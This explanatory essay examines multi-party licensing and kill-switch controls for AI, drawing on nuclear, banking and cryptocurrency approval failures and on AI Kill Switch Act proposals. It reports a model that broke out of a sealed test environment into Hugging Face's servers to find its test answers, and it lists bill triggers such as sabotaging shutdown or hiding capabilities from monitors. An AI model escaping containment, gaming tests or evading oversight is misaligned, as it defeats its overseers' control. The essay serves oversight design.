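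On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which was to take them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for disposal. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six had live nuclear ones. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day. Nobody realised what it was carrying until a ground crew at Barksdale inspected the missiles, about 36 hours after the mistake.

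The staff who entered the storage building did not check every missile. The crew that towed the missiles away did not wait for a proper check, and the control centre did not look up the missiles' status in its records. The bomber's navigator then inspected only the missiles under one wing, which had the dummies. Four independent checks would rarely all miss the same error, so each group probably assumed that the one before it had done its job, much like the nurses in the double-checking trials.

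The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incident in 2008. It found that attention to nuclear work had declined over many years, and it criticised storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together. The safeguard that failed was verification before a handover. The locks on the warheads did not fail, and nobody tried to arm the weapons, but the locks could not show where the weapons were.

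Current missile rules include a check that is harder to skip. Before some launch tests, two people who did not help prepare the silo must physically inspect it, and they must inspect it again if anyone later enters the launch tube. For an AI model, the fingerprint check could perform part of this inspection even if everyone assumed that a colleague had looked.

### A yearly assessment without an expiry date

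The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so it needed another way to find out whether its ageing weapons still worked. Every year, the directors of the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories assess the safety, reliability and performance of each type of weapon their laboratory is responsible for. They must also state whether resolving any problem requires an explosive test. Their reports go to the secretaries of defence and energy, then to the president and Congress.

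The laboratory directors rely on computer simulations, experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, and inspections of disassembled weapons. Like AI evaluators, they cannot safely test under real conditions. The laboratories also designed the weapons, so they have an interest in a favourable result. The law therefore requires them to use "red teams", groups of experts who challenge the findings.

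This is a demanding form of re-certification, but no certification expires. If a report arrived late or found a serious fault, every weapon would stay in service until somebody decided to withdraw or repair it. That is tolerable for a weapon that normally sits unused in a silo, but a faulty AI model would keep answering customers in the meantime.

### Ten-year reviews of reactors

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the fuel. If the power fails, the rods drop and the chain reaction stops within seconds. The reactor is therefore fail-closed against a loss of electricity, but not against the loss of its licence, because nothing in it checks whether the licence is current.

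The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to periodic safety reviews, published in 2013, recommends a full review about every ten years. The review covers 14 subjects, including the plant's design, the ageing of its parts, hazards such as floods, lessons from other plants, and its management. Reviewers compare the plant with current standards as well as those that applied when it was built. Any gap may lead to repairs, a change in procedure or a reasoned decision to accept it, and AI keyholders could handle gaps in the same way.

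The French nuclear power station at Fessenheim shows how such a review can force changes. After the third ten-year review of its first reactor, the national regulator decided in July 2011 that the reactor could run for up to ten more years only if the operator, EDF, added an emergency cooling system by the end of 2012 and thickened the concrete floor beneath the reactor by June 2013. The floor was unusually thin, and in a severe accident molten fuel might have burned through it. EDF did the work, and the reactor ran until the government closed the plant in 2020 for political reasons.

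French reactors have no fixed end date, so the regulator uses the review to impose conditions rather than letting permission lapse. American licences expire, originally after 40 years, a term Congress chose for economic rather than technical reasons. But an operator that applied for renewal at least five years early could keep its reactor running until the regulator decided. The first licence for Indian Point 2, near New York City, reached its end date in September 2013, and the reactor ran for another five years before the regulator renewed the licence.

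This rule protected operators from a slow regulator. If AI companies had the same protection, keyholders who could not reach a decision would in effect approve any system whose file the company had submitted on time. A short grace period with a fixed end is safer.

The ten-year interval is also a poor guide for AI, because a reactor's design changes slowly and regulators inspect the plant throughout the decade. The most useful part of reactor reviews for AI keyholders is that a regulator can let a reactor keep operating on condition that the operator makes specific improvements by a set date.

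The missile procedure suits a different set of AI decisions, such as publishing a model's weights or starting a very large training run. Like a launch, these happen only if someone acts, so a missing signature leaves things as they are. A company could therefore require all five signatures for them, which would be impractical for monthly renewals.

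## How banks and cryptocurrency holders divide and renew approval

Banks divide approval far more often than missile crews do. When a customer asks a bank to wire a large sum, one employee usually enters the payment and another releases it. Cryptocurrency holders have built a similar rule into software that works without a bank. Under both arrangements, hundreds of millions of dollars have gone to the wrong people even though everyone required to approve the payments did so. Courts, companies and governments have documented how this happened, so these cases are good evidence of how AI keyholders might fail.

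### One person enters, another releases

Many large payments between US banks travel over Fedwire, a service of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. A single payment can be as large as $999,999,999.99, and it is final and irrevocable as soon as it settles, according to the FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a guide for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator. A bank therefore has to catch mistakes before it sends the money. It typically divides the work among four people:

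1. An administrator creates staff accounts and sets their limits, but cannot make payments.
2. One employee enters the amount and the recipient.
3. Another employee checks the entry against the customer's instruction and releases the payment.
4. Someone else later reconciles the accounts, which means comparing the bank's records with an independent source.

Small institutions may not have enough staff to divide approval among employees. *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), a guide from the NCUA, which regulates US credit unions, allows a credit union with few employees to ask a board member to approve payments.

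The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004) gives two reasons for separating duties: each person's work helps prove that the other's is accurate, and fraud becomes much less likely. Separation prevents fraud only if the two employees do not conspire. Even honest employees will miss a mistake that rests on a wrong belief they share, and colleagues with the same training often share such beliefs.

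Banks also set limits by amount. A clerk might be able to release up to $100,000 and a manager up to $10 million, and anything larger might need two senior managers. A dishonest manager could get around the $10 million limit by sending 20 payments of $9 million, so the bank needs a limit on the daily total as well. Examiners also look for restrictions on the time of day and the recipient's country, and for special procedures when a recipient is new.

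AI keyholders could adopt a similar scale, from two signatures for a three-day emergency extension to four for doubling the computation a model can use.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and had to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. On 11 August it sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan in full. The trial court's decision of February 2021 describes how three people came to approve the payment.

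Some of the lenders were leaving the loan. The easiest way to pay them in Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying everyone. Staff then had to divert the principal (the borrowed sum) to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest would go to the other lenders. According to Citibank's manual, this required changing three settings.

A contractor's employee changed one of the settings. A second employee of the contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager gave final approval by email: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three believed that one setting was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't give the amount. The warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave.

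Adding a third reviewer did not help because all three checked the settings against the same mistaken idea of how the software worked. Anyone reading the screen would have seen the mistake if it had shown the total about to leave the bank next to the $7.8 million that was due. AI keyholders could make the same kind of error if a renewal request listed a changed setting but not its effect, for example that the model could now send email from customers' accounts.

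Citibank noticed the next day and asked for its money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million, according to Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*. The trial court let the second group keep the money, partly because they could reasonably have thought that such a sophisticated bank would not make such a large mistake. People outside an organisation tend to take its approval as proof that somebody checked, and a hospital might treat three signatures on an AI licence the same way.

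An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022. Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) gives the court's two main reasons: the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked questions, and Revlon did not owe them the principal until 2023. Citibank settled with the ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). The dispute took more than two years to resolve, even though every recipient was a known business within a New York court's jurisdiction.

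### Wallets that need several signatures

A network of computers, rather than a central bank, keeps a cryptocurrency's shared record of who owns what, called a blockchain. Whoever has the private key to an account can send its contents anywhere. To avoid relying on a single key, owners of large sums often use a multi-signature wallet. Curvegrid's *The Bybit Safe Wallet Hack* (2025) explains that such a wallet is typically a smart contract, a program on the blockchain, that releases money only when enough keyholders, such as two out of three, have signed.

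A multi-signature wallet's program counts separate signatures, as the servers in the fictional data centre do, whereas a threshold signature would reach it as a single signature. But an engineer at the company that owns the money can't delete the check, because the whole network runs it. Multi-signature wallets are therefore a good test of what happens when a quorum rule works as its designers intended.

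The wallet program cannot check whether a signature came from the key's owner or a thief, or whether the owner understood the message. There is also no bank to reverse a payment. Many wallets let a quorum replace the keyholders or the program itself, so the number of signatures needed to send one payment can also be enough to give away the whole wallet.

### Five of nine keys at Ronin

The game company Sky Mavis ran Ronin, a blockchain for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved currency in and out through a bridge, which needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that held the keys. On 23 March 2022, an attacker with five keys withdrew 173,600 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. Fortune (2022) put the value at about $622 million.

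Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's own account, explains how the attacker got the five signatures. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and the attacker gained access to all four after deceiving one employee. The fifth validator belonged to Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game Axie Infinity. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. Sky Mavis stopped using this arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and in March the attacker used it to get the fifth signature.

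Sky Mavis held four of the nine keys, and any five made a quorum. If each key had a separate holder and a 5% chance of theft, an attacker would have about a 0.003% chance of getting five. If one company held four keys that could be stolen together, the chance would rise to about 1.1%. If that company could also sign for a fifth, it would rise to 5%, the same as for a single key.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Ronin's *Community Alert* states that the company discovered the theft only when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. A bank that reconciled its accounts every evening would have found the loss within a day.

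Sky Mavis promised to refund users. It also said it would require a person to approve withdrawals of that size and would increase the number of validators to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100. Extra validators are useful only if other organisations run them on their own systems. If Sky Mavis had held the same share of 100 validators as it had of the nine, one deceived employee would have exposed 44 keys.

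### What Bybit's signers saw

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its customers' ether in a "cold" wallet, which is normally offline. According to the security training firm Cyfrin, three of six keyholders had to sign transfers from it. On 21 February 2025, three of them approved what looked like a routine transfer to the exchange's everyday wallet, and thieves took about 400,000 ether, worth $1.46 billion.

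The MSMT, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, reported on the theft in October 2025. North Korean hackers had broken into Safe{Wallet}, the company that provided Bybit's wallet software, and altered the web page where Bybit's staff viewed transactions. The page showed an ordinary transfer, but the message the keyholders signed gave the hackers control of the wallet's smart contract.

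The attackers did not need to steal a key or forge a signature. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), which supports the wallet's development, reported that outside researchers had found no flaw in the smart contracts. Bybit (2025) reported that investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. Both statements can be true, because the attack relied on a difference between what the web page showed the signers and the message they signed.

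The keyholders signed with hardware wallets, small devices that hold a private key and display some details of each transaction on their own screens. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, had checked the web address and the destination on the page but admitted that he "didn't check fully" on the hardware wallet.

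This was careless for a transaction from such a large wallet, but the transaction may not have been easy to check on the device. Zealynx, a security firm, warns that a hardware wallet shows only the data the computer sends it, and such devices often display a complicated transaction as a code that few people can interpret. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* reports that Zhou also said every signer had seen the same false page. If all six keyholders relied on that page, requiring six signatures would not have stopped the theft.

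Requiring a signature from a second organisation does not necessarily prevent theft. In July 2024, North Korean hackers stole $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX, whose wallet required three signatures from WazirX and one from Liminal, an outside custody firm. Investigators found no evidence of tampering with the three devices that WazirX's staff used to sign. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that some security researchers suspect the hackers altered the request, so that people who meant to approve a transfer instead approved a change to the wallet's smart contract.

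Bybit could afford to cover its customers' losses, but WazirX lost 45% of its users' assets and stopped normal operations. The MSMT found that by September 2025 the hackers had converted everything they took from Bybit into ordinary money.

### Reviewing who has access

An approval rule weakens over time if people keep powers they no longer need. Bank examiners therefore check whether the list of people who can send wires is up to date. In its guide, the FDIC tells them to look for former employees still on the list and for anyone with more than one login, who might be able to enter a payment under one and release it under another. The NCUA's *Wire Transfer Review Procedures* suggests comparing each person's access with their job title.

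Since 2021, institutions that use the Federal Reserve's payment connections have also had to assess their own security each year and declare that they have done so. The declaration is weaker evidence than the assessment's findings would be, because it confirms only that the assessment took place.

Such reviews can easily become a formality. A manager can approve a list of 300 access rights in a minute. Removing a right that somebody still needs brings an immediate complaint, whereas leaving an unnecessary one in place usually has no visible effect. Security staff often say that managers approve these lists unread, but there seem to be no good measurements of how often this happens. The hospital and software studies of approval fatigue make it plausible, though reviewing a list of colleagues once a year is a different task from responding to a stream of warnings.

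A careful review can also come too late. At Ronin, the unused permission lasted roughly three to four months before the attacker found it. A yearly review would probably have missed it, and a quarterly one might have caught it. If Axie DAO had granted the permission for 30 days at a time, it would have expired by early January even if no one had remembered to revoke it.

An access review, like a kill switch, works only if someone acts. Expiry is safer for delegated powers because it takes effect without anyone acting, and it adds little work when the permission was meant to be temporary. Frequent expiry of permissions that staff use every day would bring back approval fatigue.

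### Revalidating banks' models

Banks use mathematical models to estimate things such as how many borrowers will fail to repay. A faulty model can distort thousands of decisions before anyone notices, so checking a model resembles re-certifying an AI system more than checking a payment does.

For 15 years, the main US guidance on how banks should review their models was SR 11-7, a 2011 document. The FDIC's text (2024) said banks should review every model at least once a year to see whether it worked as intended and whether the existing checks were sufficient. It also said they should validate material changes, and that repeating the full validation at a fixed interval was good practice. The annual review could confirm earlier work, so a bank did not have to repeat every test each year.

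Validators should have no stake in the result and enough authority to challenge the people who built the model. According to the guidance, a model's users are unreliable critics because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A company that earns money from an AI model has the same bias. Regulators also wanted banks to record how often staff overrode a model's output, since frequent overrides suggest that the model needs work. AI keyholders could similarly record emergency extensions, since needing one every other month would mean the renewal procedure was at fault.

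On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no minimum frequency for reviews. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose, how much it changes and other practical matters. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

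The regulators wanted the effort to match the risk, which is reasonable because a yearly review of a trivial model takes time that validators could spend on a dangerous one. But a fixed date also protects validators from managers who want to postpone an awkward review, and the new guidance removes that protection.

The main US guidance on bank models also excludes generative AI (including chatbots) and AI agents, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. The exclusion avoids forcing rules for statistical models onto systems that work very differently, but it leaves the models likely to change fastest without a review schedule in the guidance.

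Neither document requires permission to expire. A bank's model can keep running when its review is overdue, unless the bank's own policy or software stops it. An AI operating licence would add an expiry requirement.

### Rules for AI keyholders

These cases suggest two rules for the fictional company. Its five keyholders already work for separate organisations, but each should also sign on equipment that no other keyholder or shared supplier can control. Before they start, someone should check which companies could reach each key through their software, staff or cloud accounts.

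Each device should also read the licence itself and display in plain words which model it covers, how many machines, which tools and until when. A person can't interpret a fingerprint alone, so the device should compare it with the one in the auditor's test report and show whether they match. At least two keyholders should use display software from different suppliers, and they should refuse to sign if their displays differ. These checks would be easier for an AI licence than for a cryptocurrency transaction, because a licence can have a short, fixed format.

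Bybit's keyholders signed a message that changed who controlled the wallet. The equivalent for an AI system would be a message that replaced the list of keyholders or lowered the quorum from three to one. Zealynx advises wallet owners never to mix maintenance with payments. AI keyholders could likewise use one set of keys for renewals and another for changes to the rules, so that nobody could disguise a rule change as a monthly renewal.

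Delegated powers should have an end date and a narrow scope. If the university laboratory lets the auditor sign for it during August, the permission should end on 31 August and cover one model. Even then, an attacker who broke into the auditor's systems in August would have two of the three signatures needed. Appointing a temporary keyholder from another organisation would be safer.

Finally, large changes should wait before they take effect. Zealynx recommends such delays, called time locks, for cold wallets. Even a delay of one day would help only if somebody read the pending change and saw that it was wrong. Zhou got an emergency call about 30 minutes after signing, according to Cyfrin, but that call came because the money had gone. During a delay, no money would be missing to prompt such a call. Bybit had three other keyholders who could have checked the change if they had used a different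 display.

The fictional company could send every pending rule change to all five keyholders and wait seven days, during which any two could cancel it. Ordinary renewals would not need the wait, because the company already applies ten days early. Changes that reduce risk should take effect immediately. For instance, a quorum could suspend a stolen key at once but wait a week before adding its replacement.

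### One payment and a month of unknown acts

If the screen is accurate, someone approving a payment can know almost everything that matters about it, including the amount, the recipient and the reason. The correct details are settled before they sign, usually in a contract or an invoice. Citibank's staff could have compared the total with the interest due, and an accurate screen would have shown Bybit's staff that they were handing over their wallet.

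An AI keyholder learns much less from a truthful screen. The screen can show that the licence covers the tested model on the agreed machines for 30 days, but not the ten million answers the model will give in that time. All five keyholders could therefore fully understand the licence and still approve a model that gives harmful advice.

A closer parallel in banking is a trader's limit. The bank doesn't know which trades the trader will make next month, so it caps the amount at risk and measures gains and losses in dollars every day. Limits on computation and tools could serve a similar purpose for an AI model, but nobody keeps a daily account of the harm a model has done, and some of that harm may not appear for years.

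Refusing a payment also does less damage than refusing a licence, because a lapsed licence stops a service that people are using. If nobody releases a payment, the money stays where it is and the bank can usually send it the next day, perhaps with a late penalty.

The company could narrow the gap by excluding some acts from the monthly licence. If the model works as an agent, it might need separate approval from two people for each payment above $10,000 or each deletion of a customer's database. Those acts are specific enough for people to check in advance. The list of excluded acts would have to stay short to avoid approval fatigue.

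## Who should hold the keys

The fictional company's keyholders are its head of safety, the firm that owns its data centre, a regulator, an auditor and a university laboratory. A law could instead give the keys to five company directors or to five governments. Any of these groups could run a three-of-five rule, but they would know different things, face different pressures and refuse for different reasons.

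| Keyholder | Whom it can restrain | What it knows best | Likeliest route to capture | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers | Rogue staff | The model and its faults | Pay, shares and dismissal | The company can replace them |
| Independent auditor | The company | What the company shows it | Fees and future contracts | The company may look for another auditor |
| One government | Every company on its territory | Intelligence, and incidents at several companies | Lobbying and party politics | The company goes to court or moves abroad |
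| Several governments | Companies and one another | Each other's conduct | Threats and private deals | It depends on how many must sign |
| Affected citizens | The operator of a local system | How the system treats them | Persuasion and false identities | The system pauses for review |

No AI system runs on licences from any of these groups yet, so the comparison relies on proposals and on how companies and governments use their existing powers.

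### Company officers and auditors

A company's head of safety can read a model's raw logs, question the engineers who built it and act within minutes. Outsiders rarely know as much, so a quorum with nobody from the company would often decide with worse information. But the company can dismiss its own officers, so the keys they hold protect well against a rogue employee and poorly against the company's leaders.

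Even a company that wants to control its model can fail. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A model broke out of a sealed test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, to find the answers to its test. OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent this, so the incident is better evidence of fallibility than of bad faith. An outside keyholder who saw only the plan for the test might have missed the danger too.

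*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI's case for government switches, considers a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system. Reaching the right people and persuading them to shut it down could take hours, days or longer. A quorum would not remove that delay unless outsiders could reach the keyholders directly. Keyholders should therefore be required to accept evidence from anyone, including the company's competitors, and to record what they did with it.

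An auditor depends less on the company than a company officer does, but an auditor that refuses approval may lose the client and put off others. A regulator could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor and setting the fee. An auditor can judge whether the evidence meets a standard, but it has no special claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, which is the usual argument for giving a government a key.

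### An order that took two models offline

The US government has already stopped AI models without holding a key. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, reports that the models returned on 1 July.

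Lieu writes that the government acted because it thought the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents, and the government may have been right. Rozenshtein objects that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. The order was worded to apply to foreigners, but it cut off Americans as well.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

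Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to replace such improvised orders with a power designed for AI emergencies. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. It would cover a system only if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices, and if the company sells access to it and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

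The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, or something milder, after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system behaved in a way that its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of damage.
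- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last item is very broad. It might cover an AI agent that deleted a customer's files while trying to fix a fault, so how it is applied would depend largely on the Secretary's judgement and on the requirement that any order be proportionate.

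The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither would have to agree. Requiring all three signatures would help less than it seems, because the president can dismiss all three.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

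Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the maximum penalty for defiance, the smallest company covered would lose a full year's revenue from the model in 25 days, while a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could defy the order for a whole year and lose about 15% of that revenue. A chip that needs a licence to run would stop working without one, whichever company owned it.

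Under the bill, one official can act alone and permission to run never expires, so the bill lacks both of the control's main features. A shutdown order has no end date either, so a model could run until the Secretary acted and then stay off indefinitely. Congress could make the order lapse after a set period, for example 14 days, unless a court renewed it.

The bill might also not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, but the bill covers incidents outside testing and systems that companies offer to others. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the new members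 arrived in January.

Lieu compares the power to product recalls and cites polling in which 86% of voters wanted companies to keep the ability to slow or shut off their systems. That is strong support for having a switch, but it does not show that voters want one official to control it. The recall comparison is reasonable but limited, because hospitals may depend on an AI system in a way they rarely depend on a recalled product such as a toy.

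### California and Britain

California has moved towards a similar power in stages. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, the bill's successor, SB 53, required developers only to disclose whether they kept that ability. The Governor of California's November 2026 recommendations, not yet law, return to the earlier idea. They would give the state the emergency shutdown power, require independently verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

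If the federal government and California both acquired a shutdown power, either could stop a model on its own, so the model could run only while both allowed it. Congress might prevent this by overriding state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that, as introduced, a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better. The bill's list of barred duties does not mention shutdown powers, so its effect on California's plan is unclear.

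Britain is following neither example for now. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated in late November 2026 that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

### Objections to a government key

Critics of giving governments a key worry first about abuse. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. A government willing to misuse a procurement law might also misuse a signing key. The court acted as a check in this case, but judges need something to examine, so a government keyholder that refuses to sign should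 have to give written reasons by a fixed date.

An honest official can also make a mistake. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Suppose an official mistakes a harmless incident for an emergency 10% of the time and misses a real emergency equally often. If two of three such officials had to agree on a shutdown, and judged independently, both error rates would fall to 2.8%. This is a good argument for requiring a joint signature on shutdown orders, though it would be weaker if all three officials read the same intelligence briefing. Waiting for a second signature could also delay a shutdown by hours.

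Licensing can also entrench large companies. If preparing the evidence for renewals costs $1 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $5 million. The Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold mostly avoids this problem, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

The harm to people who depend on a model is harder to avoid. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and suggests moving users to a backup or an earlier version. A hacker who could send a convincing order could also use a mandatory switch to turn off services across the country. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. That seems too strong for an order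 that a company's own staff carry out, but it is a reasonable worry about an automatic switch.

None of these objections shows that a company should decide alone. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity". The poll measures opinion rather than the risk itself, but people who would bear the risk have a reasonable claim to be represented, and a company's board does not represent them.

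### Licences from several governments

Dividing the key among governments would make it harder for any one of them to abuse it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, examine how this might work on chips with the proposed FlexHEG processor. They suggest one signing rule for licences and a different one for changes to the rules that every chip enforces.

For an operating licence, a signature from any one of a set of major states would be enough, so only a unanimous refusal could turn off somebody's chips. Suppose there are five governments, each with a 20% chance of licensing a dangerous system and a 20% chance of refusing a safe one for political reasons. If they decide independently, the results are:

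| Signatures needed | Dangerous system gets a licence | Safe system is refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 67% | 0.03% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

The any-one rule suits chips that nobody admits to owning. Aarne and Petrie describe a government that claims to have lost some chips and secretly uses them. The missing chips would stop working if every state refused to license them. But the suspected government could license them itself, so the others would need proof that it had not, such as a public log of every licence.

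For rule changes, Aarne and Petrie start from a requirement that every approving state sign. Each state's public key goes into the chip at assembly, and each set of rules expires after a few months. No state can then rewrite the rules to suit itself. But the state most willing to take risks can block any new restriction, and a larger group is more likely to include such a state. Small states could share one key as a bloc, which would give them a say without giving each one a veto.

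### Deadlock and leverage

If all the states must sign and the old rules expire before they agree on new ones, every chip locks. A state could exploit the deadline by refusing to sign until the others shared their technology or dropped a sanction. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly finds a way to bypass the control on its own chips. It could then switch off its rivals' chips by refusing every update, while its own kept running.

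The proposed remedy is to require fewer signatures to extend the existing rules than to change them. If one signature is enough for an extension, no state can make demands of the others by refusing to sign. But a state could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centres. If an extension takes a majority, no state can cheat in this way alone, but in a group of three, two states can still make demands of the third by refusing together.

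Attestation would show which rules a chip was running, though a state could claim the chips in question were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

Voting would prevent any single party from vetoing a change. But a group of states with enough votes could, for instance, slow down a type of chip that only one country uses. Major states would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block a change alone. Aarne and Petrie add that large multinational companies might have enough influence to negotiate their own votes. Giving companies votes would be a serious mistake in a licensing scheme, because a company with a key could help keep its competitors out.

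Some people may regard the veto as an advantage. If AI could endanger everyone, one can reasonably argue that development should continue only while all the major powers consent. The veto would be much easier to accept if a deadlock stopped only research chips, while chips serving hospitals fell back on a limited set of permitted uses. Aarne and Petrie consider that fallback technically very challenging for early versions of the hardware.

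### A treaty limit on training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* would have countries settle much of the decision in advance by agreeing on a limit. It proposes putting quotas in chips and having inspectors track the chips and check their buyers. It mentions 10<sup>25</sup> operations per training run as a possible starting ceiling. A cluster running at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, another threshold regulators have discussed, would reach that ceiling in about 28 hours.

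A fixed limit on computation is harder to abuse than an official's discretion, because it applies equally to friends and enemies. But it goes out of date. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the limit would have to drop to about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> after three years to block the same model. Under the proposal, an expert panel would therefore revise the limit regularly and have the power to change it quickly. Those experts would become keyholders in practice, and states would bargain over who appointed them.

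Either international design needs rival powers to join and stay. Aarne and Petrie answer the common objection that each would cheat to win a race. Their reasoning can be illustrated with scores of 1 for the present balance of power, 1.5 for winning the race and 0 for losing it. If the side that cheats first has a 75% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.125 on average, more than the 1 for staying in. But if the race also brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe scored at −1, the value of cheating falls to 0.91. With these scores, staying in is better whenever leaders put the chance of catastrophe above about 6%, though a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated would still cheat.

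Aarne and Petrie, who helped to design the hardware for joint keys, also think that an agreement between governments to inspect one another would probably be more stable than one whose rules are locked into the chips. If inspectors caught one side cheating, the other could respond at once. Under locked rules, the honest side would first have to find a way to unlock its own chips. This is a substantial argument against giving governments joint keys at all.

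### A vote by the people affected

States may agree on a licence that local people dislike. Chandra and colleagues would let those people vote on an AI agent, such as one that allocates a city's electricity, by committing units of their special currency, of which the agent has none. Quadratic funding turns the units on each side into effective support:

$$S=\left(\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}\right)^2$$

where $c_j$ is the number of units that person j commits.

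In their example, five supporters commit 4 units each and one objector commits 36. Simply adding up the units would favour the objector by 36 to 20. The formula counts the supporters' units as 100 and the objector's as 36, so the supporters win by 64. Chandra and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, many modest contributors can generally outweigh a rich one in this way. One assumption is that everybody knows how much the others value the agent, which would rarely be true in a city.

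Under the earlier rule, the agent needs a margin of 40 to start and 20 to continue, so a margin of 64 lets it start. If a second objector then commits 4 units, the objectors' total becomes (6 + 2)² = 64 and the margin falls to 36, which is enough for the agent to continue but would not have been enough to start. A third objector with 4 units raises the objectors' total to 100, which reduces the margin to zero and stops the agent. Approval also requires a minimum level of support, so that a few enthusiasts cannot approve an agent when nobody else takes part.

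The formula makes false identities very valuable. If the first objector could pose as nine people with 4 units each, the same 36 units would count as (9 × 2)² = 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system has already verified that each voter is a distinct person. Rewarding breadth also disadvantages minorities, since the lone objector may be the one household that the agent keeps cutting off.

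To protect objectors, the operator posts a bond before the agent runs. If an independent process confirms that the agent did harm, the objectors it harmed receive the bond. In return, an operator that stays within the approved limits owes nothing more. This limit on liability gives a company a reason to accept outside control, but victims would bear any loss above the bond.

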